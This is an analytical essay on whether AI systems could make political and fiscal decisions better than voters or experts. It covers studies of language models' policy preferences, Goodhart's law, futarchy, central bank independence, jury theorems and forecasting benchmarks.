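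One policy can also do at least as well as another on every indicator and better on some, so that the weights make no difference. If there are seven outcomes, such as growth, inflation and unemployment, and each can be either good or bad, there are 128 possible packages of outcomes and 8,128 pairs of different packages. In 2,059 of those pairs, about 25%, one package is better in this sense. With three outcomes the share would be 68%, and with twelve only about 6%. Such cases are probably rarer in real politics, because politicians tend to drop a proposal that is inferior in every way before it reaches a vote.

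Partial agreement about weights settles far more. If everyone agreed on the order of importance of the seven outcomes, but not on how much more important each was than the next, 78% of the pairs would have a clear winner. Something similar is true of inequality. A policy C that gives the three people 25, 50 and 110 beats policy A at every level of aversion to inequality, including zero, because the poorest person has more, and so do the poorest two together and all three together. But the richest person gets 110 instead of 120, and anyone who thinks that person was entitled to the 120 will object.

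These tests give mixed results on the disputes discussed so far. They do not settle the choice between A and B, or the 2006 disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus, though the later survey narrowed that disagreement. They can't settle the whole dispute over vehicle standards, but they could show that one estimate rests on a factual mistake, such as a misreading of what car buyers want. The finance ministry's schedule does well on revenue, poverty and jobs, the three indicators its forecast covers. If a fourth indicator showed that the schedule made middle-income people much poorer, its advantage would again depend on how the indicators were weighted.

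### The weights inside language models

An AI system that recommends policies has to weigh their outcomes, even without instructions on how to do so. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) estimated these weights with a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a choice at once to measure how much each one matters. The prompts cast a language model as a finance minister, central banker or similar official who had to recommend for or against a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. There were five kinds of policy, including a fiscal stimulus and a tax reform. Each came with forecasts of seven outcomes, and each outcome took one of two values, which made 640 scenarios in total. Chupilkin ran each scenario 100 times on GPT-4o mini, then repeated the stimulus scenarios on four other models.

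| Outcome | Change in GPT-4o mini's score, all policies | Range across five models, stimulus only |
|---|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 | −12.1 to −41.7 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 | −6.8 to −22.6 |
| Higher inequality | −14.3 | −9.2 to −17.4 |
| Greater financial risk | −12.7 | −6.7 to −15.0 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 | −5.8 to −17.7 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 | −1.7 to −11.9 |
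| Higher growth | +2.9 | −0.9 to +6.3 |

All five models reacted most strongly to unemployment and gave growth little weight, a pattern Chupilkin describes as left of centre. The experiment shows that the models were not neutral between political ends, but it gives weaker support for that label. It had no human respondents for comparison, and wanting financial stability is not particularly left-wing.

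The ranking of the outcomes also depends on the levels Chupilkin chose for each. High and low growth differed by 1.5 percentage points, while high and low inflation differed by about 3. Per percentage point, GPT-4o mini gave the two almost equal weight, 2.0 for growth and 2.4 for inflation. Chupilkin acknowledges that the prompts gave little context and asked for an immediate score with no explanation. The models are also several generations old.

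In the newer *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 language models distributed tasks among 12 smaller ones of varying ability. Receiving a task counted as a benefit. Giving most tasks to the ablest recipients produced more correct answers for the cost, but left the others with little. Most of the 20 models favoured efficiency and accepted severe inequality, which is hard to reconcile with the strong dislike of inequality in Chupilkin's results. Threats and temptations in the prompt made the models' allocations more equal.

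Shi and colleagues scored each model by multiplying efficiency by equality. On that score, handing out tasks at random would have come sixth, ahead of 15 of the models. A rule that always chose whoever had received the fewest tasks beat every model, and so did a rule that favoured the most efficient recipients. The first rule scored higher than the second, but the second would have won if the formula had squared efficiency. Shi and colleagues chose multiplication so that no model could do well by sacrificing one goal completely. That choice is reasonable, but it also reflects a view about how much equality is worth.

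Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. On average the models gave pensions 15.3% of the Spanish budget, although pensions take 40% to 45% of actual social spending in Europe. They gave housing 8.7%, about four times its actual share. The study treats these gaps as bias, but existing budgets reflect past promises and the voting power of pensioners as well as need, so a departure from them is not necessarily an error. The comparison is also uneven, because the models had to fund education, justice and environmental programmes from the same money, while the actual shares for pensions, health and four other items already total roughly 93%.

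Two further studies make it harder to attribute values to a model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested how twelve models chose among investments. All were risk-averse, but how much depended on which company had built the model. Moving an option within the list could also change how strongly a model favoured it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' answers on 15 standard tests of preference with how they played games about sharing resources. The test answers did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, although behaviour in one game helped to predict behaviour in another. So the weights that Chupilkin found in a questionnaire may not be the ones a model would use if it set taxes.

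Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified, and it matched their targets closely. A government could perhaps train a model in the same way to give a chosen weight to inequality or debt. It would then have to specify those weights itself instead of relying on ones that a model had picked up by accident.

### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator can become unreliable when it is used as a target, even if people agree on it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

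This happens partly because people respond to the target. In the early 2000s the English health service required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that recorded times in some areas bunched just under eight minutes, and that some services had altered their records. Similarly, a system that has learned how people report their income under tax schedules written by legislators may forecast badly once it writes the schedule itself, because people will look for ways around the new one. Ten years of accurate forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of how well it would govern.

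The law applies even when nobody cheats. Suppose the ministry's system estimates the benefit of thousands of schedules, and its errors vary as much as the real benefits do. If both follow a bell curve, about half of the winning schedule's apparent advantage over the average will be error, because the search favors schedules that the system happened to overrate. A more powerful search finds schedules with higher scores, but it also widens the gap between the winner's score and its real benefit.

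Third, an indicator can leave out something that people value. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model proposed tax and pension policies, simulated their effects on an economy and chose the best by gross domestic product (GDP). It scored higher than the same model without the simulator. On pensions, it chose later retirement and, in later years, generally lower contributions. People worked more hours, but their consumption rose only modestly. GDP includes what they produced in the extra hours but does not subtract the years of retirement they gave up.

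Elected politicians can also game measures of performance, for example by cutting taxes before an election to improve the figures that voters notice. A government can reduce this gaming by using several indicators, auditing them and changing them when they stop working. But someone has to notice when an indicator no longer tracks what people care about, which requires a view of what matters that does not come from the indicator.

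### Is politics an optimisation problem?

The philosopher Daniel Innerarity thinks the whole approach misunderstands politics. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023), he argues that algorithms can solve only problems that someone has already defined. Political goals are often vague or disputed, and people disagree about what the problem is. High rents, for example, might be a problem of too few homes, low wages or too much property in the hands of investors. For Innerarity, a decision is political when it is still unclear what to do after people have gathered all the evidence and heard all the experts. He thinks more data cannot remove such decisions, so the limit on algorithms is permanent. A government could hand politics over to AI, he argues, but the resulting decisions would be worse. In a later book, which UOC's *Common sense is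 the great difference between human and artificial intelligence* discusses, he also rejects a "democracy of recommendations" that would infer what citizens want from their digital footprints.

Part of the argument depends on a dated picture of machines. Innerarity describes algorithms as following binary rules and ignoring context, and contrasts them with a child who can recognise a cat after seeing two pictures. Current language models can process ambiguous text and generate objections to how a problem is framed. Even the old models in Chupilkin's experiment responded to context to some extent. GPT-4o mini weighted inflation about twice as heavily when the question concerned monetary policy as when it concerned a stimulus.

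A system can optimise without a single agreed goal by calculating the best tax schedule for each of many weightings of competing goals and showing legislators the trade-offs. Every tax schedule a legislature passes favours some weightings over others, whether or not the legislators think of it that way.

The more serious problem with Innerarity's argument is that it gives no reason why people should decide when the evidence runs out. If one choice is still better than another, a machine might be more likely to find it, and if none is, voters can't do better than a machine or a coin toss. Innerarity answers that democracy's ultimate legitimacy comes from popular authorisation rather than from good decisions. But that is a claim about who has the right to decide, and it would hold even if AI systems were excellent at politics, so it doesn't support his conclusion that they must be bad at it.

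He is right that data do not supply the goals. This does not refute the truth tenet, because people can disagree about how much inequality matters even if there is a correct answer, but it limits what a record of good results can prove. If the ministry tells its system to set ε at 0.2 and the system finds the best possible schedule for that value, the system has shown great skill at a task the ministry chose. Someone who thinks ε should be 1 can admire that skill and still think the country got the wrong tax.

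## Letting citizens choose the goals and experts or AI choose the means

If the problem is that the finance ministry chose ε, the number for aversion to inequality, voters or their representatives could choose it instead, and the AI system could then look for the schedule that does best by that value. This is the most common compromise between democracy and expert rule. Citizens decide what government should aim for, and whoever is most competent works out how to achieve it.

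### Christiano's division of labour

The philosopher Thomas Christiano worked out a version of this compromise in a 2012 chapter, which Ivanković (2015) discusses in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*. Christiano thinks citizens are in the "driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims, which include everything people value for its own sake and the trade-offs between those things. So citizens would decide both that poverty matters and how much growth to give up to reduce it. Most would do this by choosing among packages of aims that parties and civic groups put together.

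Christiano would have citizens choose the aims because he thinks expertise matters much less for this than for writing laws. People think about their values and interests in everyday life, but few have time to study tax economics. There is also no accepted test of moral competence. If the well-educated had more power over aims, many people would conclude that the law gave more weight to the interests of the well-educated.

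Experts might still pursue their own aims, or do their job badly, without citizens noticing. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, lists Christiano's four safeguards:

- **Solidarity.** Citizens can rely on experts who share their political outlook, such as economists in their own party.
- **Overlapping understanding.** An economist can explain a theory to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to voters. Each of them understands enough to catch some mistakes.
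- **Competition.** Experts from rival parties look for evidence that the other side has missed.
- **Sanctions.** Experts who are incompetent or unfaithful lose their reputations and their posts.

Prijić-Samaržija objects that these safeguards could work without citizens knowing it, and citizens would then be obeying on blind trust. She would also require citizens to have evidence that the experts are reliable, such as the experts' reputation or signs that the safeguards are working. This is sensible, but it gives citizens back some of the work that the division of labour was supposed to spare them.

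Competition is the easiest safeguard to keep if an AI system replaces the experts. A government can run systems from several developers, although systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Sanctions are harder to keep because an AI system has no career to lose, so any penalty would have to fall on its developer or on the officials who chose it.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

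The economist Robin Hanson agrees that democracies should choose the goals, but would not leave the means to a fixed group of experts. In *Futarchy*, Hanson argues that experts in power might serve themselves, and would soon stop being the people who know most. He would let anyone bet on which policies will work. Under futarchy, his name for this form of government, the ministry's tax schedule would go through four steps:

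1. The legislature defines a measure of national welfare. Suppose it is average income in thousands of dollars minus the poverty rate in percentage points, ten years from now.
2. Two betting markets open. Both trade a contract that will pay $1 for each point of the final score. Trades in one market count only if the new schedule becomes law, and trades in the other count only if it does not. When a market's condition fails, its traders get their money back.
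3. Traders expect the current schedule to produce an average income of 50 and a poverty rate of 12%, so that contract sells for $38. They expect 49.5 and 10% from the new schedule, so the other contract sells for $39.50.
4. Since the price is clearly higher with the new schedule, it becomes law. Ten years later, officials measure the score and pay the holders of the surviving contracts.

A trader who thinks the new schedule would raise the score to 41 can buy at $39.50 and expect to make $1.50. Buying pushes the price up, so people can make money by correcting the market's mistakes. The legislature's choice of how much weight to give poverty can still decide the outcome. If it had counted each point of poverty as only a fifth of a point, the forecast score would be 47.6 for the current schedule and 47.5 for the new one, and the new schedule would fail.

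Hanson points out that betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales, and that orange juice futures improved on government forecasts of Florida's weather. These results are useful, but the traders learned the outcomes quickly. Traders forecasting national welfare would have to tie up money for a decade, and no country has tried futarchy.

The prices can also reflect a correlation between a policy and the score rather than the policy's effect. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares them with the finding that people with high vitamin D levels die less often, which is largely because those people are richer and healthier to begin with. Suppose everyone knows that the new schedule would lower the score by one point. The economy is equally likely to boom, which would bring the score to 42 under the current schedule, or to slump, which would bring it to 34. If the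 legislature makes the final decision and will adopt the new schedule only in a boom, the contract that depends on adoption is worth $41 and the one that depends on keeping the current schedule is worth $34, so the harmful schedule looks seven points better.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that he has discussed this problem since 1999. It arises when new information can influence the decision after traders have set the prices. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, which is sceptical of this answer, says that Hanson and other supporters of futarchy usually reply that the market should make the decision. If the market decides before anyone knows whether a boom is coming, the new schedule is worth $37 and the current one $38, and the market correctly rejects the change. But this solution requires legislators to give up the final decision, so a government that wants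 the market only as an adviser cannot use it.

### Replacing the market with an AI forecaster

An AI forecaster could take over the second and third steps. The legislature would define welfare as before, the system would estimate the score with and without the new schedule, and the schedule with the higher estimate would become law. This would be faster and cheaper than a market, and could cover thousands of possible schedules instead of one. Officials could also ask the system what the schedule would do in a boom and in a slump, to avoid the mistake in the example. They would need to check its answers, because a system that learned from past tax changes may also confuse the effects of a policy with the conditions in which governments adopt it.

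The government would lose the market's openness. Anyone with money who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it, but a citizen who finds a mistake in the forecaster's estimate has to persuade an official to listen. But a poor citizen can't move a market price very far. A government could keep some of both advantages by letting many AI systems with different owners trade in the markets.

The incentives would change too, because traders lose money when they are wrong. Developers can train a forecaster to be accurate, but only on questions with known answers, and few of those are about national welfare over ten years.

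### What central banks show

Many democracies already separate goals from means in monetary policy. In Britain, the government sets a 2% inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England votes on the interest rate that should achieve it. Economists say the Bank has instrument independence but not goal independence. The separation is less clear in the United States, where Congress asked the Federal Reserve for maximum employment and stable prices, and the Federal Reserve itself decided in 2012 that "stable" meant 2% inflation.

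The standard argument for this arrangement is that a central bank that does not face elections can make a more believable promise of low inflation than an elected government can. A government may sincerely promise low inflation, but once workers and firms have agreed wages on that basis, it can create a brief boom by letting prices rise faster than expected. Workers foresee this, so they demand higher wages from the start, and the country gets the inflation without the boom.

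Early studies seemed to support the argument, at least for rich countries. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 of them between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Countries with more independent central banks did not have visibly slower growth or higher unemployment. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence went with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones.

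Other economists asked whether independence itself caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a politically strong financial sector, which dislikes inflation, produces both an independent bank and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained little once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies and found that journals had favoured significant results, but an effect remained after they corrected for this. Independence probably helps, though less than the first comparisons suggested.

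A good record would not settle who should have the power. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020) that economic arguments alone cannot justify independent central banks in a democracy. He also denies that expertise is enough, because experts could publicly advise politicians, who would then decide (*Unelected Power*, 2018). His further reason for independence is that politicians cannot make a credible promise themselves.

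Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints Tucker's seven criteria for handing a task to an independent agency. These would be harder for the ministry's AI system to meet than they are for a central bank.

| Tucker's criterion | Central bank setting interest rates | AI system setting income tax rates |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Yes, as an inflation target | Only if they agree on weights |
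| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Largely | No, parties fight elections over tax |
| Politicians have trouble keeping their promises | Yes | Sometimes, as with promises not to raise taxes on investments people have already made |
| The tools work, and outside experts can judge their use | Mostly | Perhaps, if outsiders can test the system |
| The agency makes no big choices about distribution or values | Mostly | No |
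| The legislature can oversee the agency | Yes | Perhaps, with technical help |
| The desire for esteem keeps decision-makers faithful | Yes | No, except for the people who run the system |

The fifth criterion is decisive for Tucker, who gives tax and social security as examples of what legislatures should not delegate. On his view, the system's better forecasts are a reason to let it advise or draft. Hanson would answer that governments have long ignored good advice, often with very bad results. That is true, but Tucker wants elected politicians to remain free to reject advice when a decision creates winners and losers.

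Central banks do not fit the criteria perfectly either. Money and Banking notes that the Federal Reserve has several unranked goals, and that its large purchases of bonds and other assets may affect how wealth is distributed. In 2017 Summers himself told Tucker that independence might no longer be justified in its current form, because inflation was too low and monetary policy had become more political. Tucker replied that elected politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus economies needed after 2008, because low interest rates anger voters with savings. He added that a government able to create money at will could tax people through inflation without the legislature's approval.

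### Why goals and means are hard to separate

People who agree on a goal can have moral objections to the means. Suppose a legislature tells an AI system to cut road deaths as cheaply as possible, and the system chooses to put a tracking device in every car. Someone who wants fewer deaths may still find this an intolerable invasion of privacy. The legislature can set limits in advance. Christiano requires aims to respect equality, and Tucker would forbid agencies to interfere with people's freedoms more than their task requires. He thinks a general cap on mortgages relative to income would break this rule, because regulators have less invasive ways to keep the financial system stable. Someone must still judge which interferences are worse, and that question of values comes up only when people look at the means.

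A deeper objection, from the philosopher Henry Richardson, is that people work out what they want partly by considering how to get it. In *Intelligence and Transparency in Health Technology Assessment* (2016), he gives the example of cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear. Deaf people's defence of their culture changed how others understood the purpose of the implants. Hip replacements raise a similar question now that some older patients want to keep competing in sport, even where this conflicts with living longer. Richardson criticises methods that rank treatments by preferences people stated before the problem arose, because such preferences can't reflect what people learn from it. The same criticism applies to a welfare measure that legislators fix before seeing the policies.

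Goals are also incomplete. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", which leaves the agency to decide what is adequate. Klosko (2005), reviewing Richardson's *Democratic Autonomy* in *Democracy and Liberty*, argues that better drafting would not solve this. Legislatures in large, complex states cannot set goals that are both definite enough to direct officials and flexible enough for varied circumstances, so officials end up choosing ends as well as means.

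Whoever interprets the goal therefore has power over it. Tucker's example is American competition law, whose statutes are very vague. In applying them, judges replaced one school of economic thought with another, and so changed national policy without a decision by elected representatives. An AI system told to reduce poverty would likewise have to decide whether to count people's incomes before or after rent, and its developer could change the answer for the whole country by retraining it. Unlike a judge, the system could answer thousands of test cases before anyone gave it power, and again after each update.

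Richardson's remedy, as Klosko describes it, is to let citizens take part when agencies write their rules. Klosko doubts that people would give up the time to study tens of thousands of pages of rules. Still, *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel 2026) cites a survey in which nearly all of 52 US government offices said that public comments had led to substantive changes in their rules. But investigators found that almost 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fabricated, and AI has since made convincing fakes almost free to produce. Nick Caputo, whose optimism about AI in government Broughel criticises, replies that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to oversee agencies.

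Another reply is to revise the goals often. In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson expects the legislature to keep editing its definition of welfare. He also considers asking randomly chosen citizens to choose between pairs of possible outcomes, and fitting a formula to their answers. Frequent edits cause trouble in a prediction market, because old bets still depend on old definitions. With an AI forecaster, this problem doesn't arise, so legislators could change the weight on poverty in the morning and see a new tax schedule by the afternoon.

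This would answer much of Richardson's objection, since legislators could notice a consequence they disliked and reconsider their goal before anything became law. They could also abuse the process, for instance by adding miles of new road to the welfare measure because they had promised to build roads. And if they keep adjusting the goal until the system produces a schedule they accept, they are choosing the schedule too, and the system is only drafting it. To leave the means entirely to the system, they would have to stop adjusting the goal before seeing the result, and people would then pay the new tax before anyone could correct what the goal had left out.

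## How well large groups of voters decide

According to Estlund's knowledge tenet, relatively few people know best how to govern. Many defenders of democracy accept that most voters know little about politics, but reply that a large group can still decide well because voting combines what its members know. If so, democracy might be the most accurate way to decide, and so the best by the epistocrats' own standard. Philosophers call this an epistemic defence of democracy.

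### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet put the idea in mathematical form in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct by a standard separate from the vote. Suppose also that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters are independent, meaning that one voter being right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding voters (keeping the number odd to avoid ties) then makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

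If three voters are each right 55% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right 16.6% of the time (0.55³) and exactly two are right 40.8% of the time (3 × 0.55² × 0.45). The majority is therefore right 57.5% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Roughly 165 such voters, deciding by majority, match a single judge who is right 90% of the time.

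How large a group must be to decide reliably depends heavily on how likely each member is to be right, as figures from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* show.

| How often each voter is right | Voters needed for the majority to be right over 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 50.5% | 7,083 |
| 51% | 1,771 |
| 55% | 71 |
| 60% | 17 |

These numbers support letting large groups decide, but they do not support giving everyone a vote. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority in a random sample of 1,001 would be right 99.9% of the time, so the millions of other votes would add almost no accuracy. The theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 16% of the time.

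The theorem may still apply to a tax schedule when people disagree about how much inequality matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes versions in which each voter judges only which option is better for him or her. Voters might well be right about that more often than a coin toss would be, and the majority would then tend to choose the option that is better for most people. That option could still be the wrong one, if 51 people gain a little from it and 49 lose a great deal.

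### When voters make the same mistakes

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another at the last moment, but it does not make them independent. They read the same news and learn the same economics at school, and a misleading report can fool millions of them at once. Caplan found such shared errors in the American public's beliefs about foreign trade.

Suppose that before one vote in five, misinformation spreads so widely that each voter is right only 45% of the time. In the other four, each voter is right 57.5% of the time, so the average is still 55%. A majority of 101 voters is then right about 78% of the time instead of 84%. An electorate of a million is almost always right without misinformation and almost always wrong with it, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding another million voters would not help. The judge who is right 90% of the time is therefore right more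 often than an electorate of any size.

A judge who believed the same misinformation every time, however, could be right on at most 80% of the votes. To reach 90%, the judge must be right at least half the time when the misinformation is circulating, so the judge's accuracy depends on how well they resist the errors that everyone else makes.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, think independence and competence can rarely both hold. We can restore independence by looking only at votes in which people saw the same evidence, since their errors may then be unrelated. But in some of those votes the shared evidence will be misleading, and most voters will be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that voters are competent more often than not. Larger groups still do better on this assumption, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the share of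 cases in which the evidence isn't misleading.

Copies of an AI model are an extreme case of voters who share errors. If the finance ministry asked 1,000 copies of its system to vote on a tax schedule, the vote would remove errors that vary from run to run, but it would be little better than a single copy at avoiding a mistake that every copy makes.

### Can a diverse group beat an able one?

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page offered a different argument for large groups, based on how people find solutions rather than how they vote on them. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, by Thompson, describes and repeats their computer simulation, which had 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value. The task was to find the highest value. Each problem solver was a program with three different step sizes between 1 and 20. It looked ahead by each of those distances, moved whenever it found a higher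 value, and stopped when none of its steps led to an improvement. Ten solvers picked at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better as a team than the ten with the best individual scores.

Hong and Page explained this by arguing that the best solvers are too similar, so they get stuck in the same places. In Thompson's run, three of the ten best solvers used the same steps of 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. Hong and Page also published a theorem that was supposed to show why, in their words, "diversity trumps ability".

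The political theorist Hélène Landemore made this result central to her case for democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, quotes her claim that for most political problems, given good deliberation and majority rule, democracy is likely to decide better than "a council of experts or a benevolent dictator". She argues that nobody can predict which problems a country will face over the coming decades, or which ways of thinking it will need to solve them, so including everyone is the safest way to have the right ones available. She has since argued for replacing elected representatives with randomly selected citizens.

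The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem adds almost nothing to its assumptions. It assumes that every solver sometimes fails, that some solver can improve on any point short of the best, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. Suppose the pool has six different solvers. If you draw 50 at random, allowing repeats, you will almost certainly get all six, and together they always succeed. If you instead draw 10,000 and keep the best 50, you will almost certainly get 50 copies of the best solver, which do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with one of its members, after assuming that the pool always succeeds and the member doesn't. Thompson also found that the proof works only if every point has a different value, a condition Hong and Page had not stated.

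Her criticism of the simulation is less decisive. She built teams that differed as much as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She therefore credited the random teams' success to randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that her finding shows a fault in the measure, and that diversity, properly understood, does explain the random teams' success.

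A bigger problem is that the best solvers in the simulation may not be anything like experts. The values around the circle are random, so there is no pattern for an expert to learn. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, by Grim, Singer and colleagues, found that the result depends on how random the values are. *Diversity and Democracy*, by Holman, Berger and colleagues, reports that the result disappears when the experts are more realistic, but returns if the group works together in a different way.

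*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) extends Thompson's criticism to Landemore. If the theorem's conditions held, a large enough random group would always end up unanimous and correct, which has never been true of a legislature. The theorem also requires all the solvers to rank the options in the same way, but people who disagree about inequality rank tax schedules differently. To show how much the choice of assumptions matters, Romaniega changes them and proves an "ability trumps diversity" theorem, which Romaniega says has no social content either.

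The theorem is too weak to support Landemore's argument, and even Landemore and Sakai, in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, call it more controversial than Condorcet's. The simulation still illustrates the plausible idea that a team of similar experts can share a blind spot. But a government could fix that by choosing experts who think differently from one another. José Luis Martí objects that the value of diversity is a reason to include many people, but not necessarily everyone.

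### Famine and growth

The record of democracies may show how well they decide, even if models can't. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The Bengal famine of 1943, which Sen estimates killed about three million people, happened under British rule. India has had no famine on that scale since independence, whereas famine killed tens of millions in China between 1958 and 1961. Sen argues that this is because a free press reports hunger early and a government that ignores it risks losing the next election.

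Critics such as Olivier Rubin doubt that democracy protects people so reliably. Malawi had held competitive elections for years when it suffered a famine in 2002, though estimates of the deaths run from hundreds to a few thousand. Sen also relies on comparing cases, and India and China differed in much besides elections. Democracy also did less well against ordinary hunger and disease. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that, because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years or so than China had in its famine.

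The evidence on economic growth is more systematic. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy. Countries tend to become democratic after their economies have shrunk, so later growth might just be recovery. To account for this, they mainly compared countries with similar recent GDP and allowed for lasting differences between them. They estimated that becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 20% over 25 years. Their long-run estimate was 21%, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way.

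A second method, which modelled how likely each country was to democratise, gave 20% to 25%. The third used the waves in which democracy often spreads through a region, as it did in Latin America in the 1980s, and gave about 25%. Democracy also had a larger effect where more people had been to secondary school, which fits the epistemic argument, although schooling could matter for other reasons.

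Ruiz Pozuelo, Slipowitz and Vuletin (2016), in *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth*, reached the opposite conclusion by asking 165 experts why particular countries had become democratic. Economic turmoil was a main cause of about 30% of the transitions. In those countries, average growth rose from −2.03% a year to −0.75% after the transition. In the other 70%, growth went from 0.77% to 0.54%, a statistically insignificant change. Ruiz Pozuelo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies mistook recovery for a benefit of democracy. They also object to using regional waves, because an economic shock such as the Latin American debt crisis can hit a whole region at once.

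That objection is strong, but the before-and-after comparison uses average growth rates, and it could miss an extra 20% over 25 years, which is only about 0.7 percentage points a year. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and neither study suggests that democracy does serious economic harm.

This evidence doesn't show how democracy compares with rule by the wise, because no country has tried rule by the wise. The nondemocracies in these studies were mostly military governments, one-party states and monarchies, and none of them chose its rulers with a fair test of competence and good faith. The nearest examples are small. Britain, for instance, let many university graduates vote a second time until 1950, but they elected only a handful of members of parliament. The evidence therefore supports democracy over the alternatives that countries have had, which is the comparison most people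 choosing a constitution need.

This evidence also does not show that crowds judge accurately. Acemoglu and colleagues measured a package that includes competitive elections, limits on the executive and some civil rights, so they could not isolate the quality of voters' judgement. In Sen's explanation, voters only need to notice a famine and blame the government, without knowing how to prevent one.

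### If one judge is better than any crowd

An epistemic defence of democracy depends on democracy being more accurate than the alternatives, so it would fail if a more accurate decision-maker existed. If an AI system were more accurate than any crowd on every political question, including how much inequality should matter, someone who valued democracy only for its accuracy would have no reason to prefer it. Landemore could answer that nobody can test a machine on problems that have not yet arisen. That is a good reason to doubt that such a system exists, but it would not be a reason to prefer democracy if one did.

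Vandamme thinks epistemic democrats have focused too much on cleverness. Good decisions must also be impartial, and rulers who answer to the whole population are less likely to favour their own group. This is a better objection to a council of human experts than the theorems are. But it depends on rulers being morally imperfect, and it would fail against a system that was both cleverer and more impartial than voters. Vandamme concedes that the epistemic argument may not defeat every hypothetical alternative to democracy.

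Voters could also use the AI system as an adviser. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, some voters copy its advice, and the rest decide independently and are right 55% of the time. In a very large electorate, the system's choice always wins once more than one voter in eleven copies it, because the independent voters' majority for the right answer is then too small to outvote the copiers when the system is wrong. The electorate is therefore right 90% of the time, the same as the system. Taking away people's votes and letting the system decide would be no more accurate, though this does not show that the voting adds anything.

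Voters can improve on an AI system that is much more accurate than any of them, but only if their errors differ from the system's. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and 101 independent voters are each right 55% of the time. The most accurate rule gives the system 11 votes and each voter one. The combined vote is then right about 93% of the time, while the voters alone would be right 84% of the time. But this rule is a version of Mill's plural voting, with the AI system getting the extra votes he wanted to give educated people. A random sample of citizens would also serve as well as the whole electorate. Accuracy alone could therefore justify asking some people what they think, but not giving everyone an equal vote.

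## What AI systems have been shown to do better than people in policy work

The system that is right 90% of the time and the finance ministry's ten-year record are both hypothetical. Researchers have tested real AI systems only on separate parts of policy work. Whoever sets tax rates has to predict events such as recessions, predict the effects of each possible tax schedule, come up with a good schedule and get ordinary facts right. Applying Estlund's knowledge tenet to machines requires evidence about all of these tasks. So far the evidence is much stronger for predicting events than for the other tasks.

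### Forecasting events

Experts are often poor at forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over about twenty years, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Tetlock later helped run forecasting tournaments in which a small group, whom he called superforecasters, did far better than the other participants. AI forecasts are now usually compared with theirs.

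The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half come from data series such as share prices and interest rates, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

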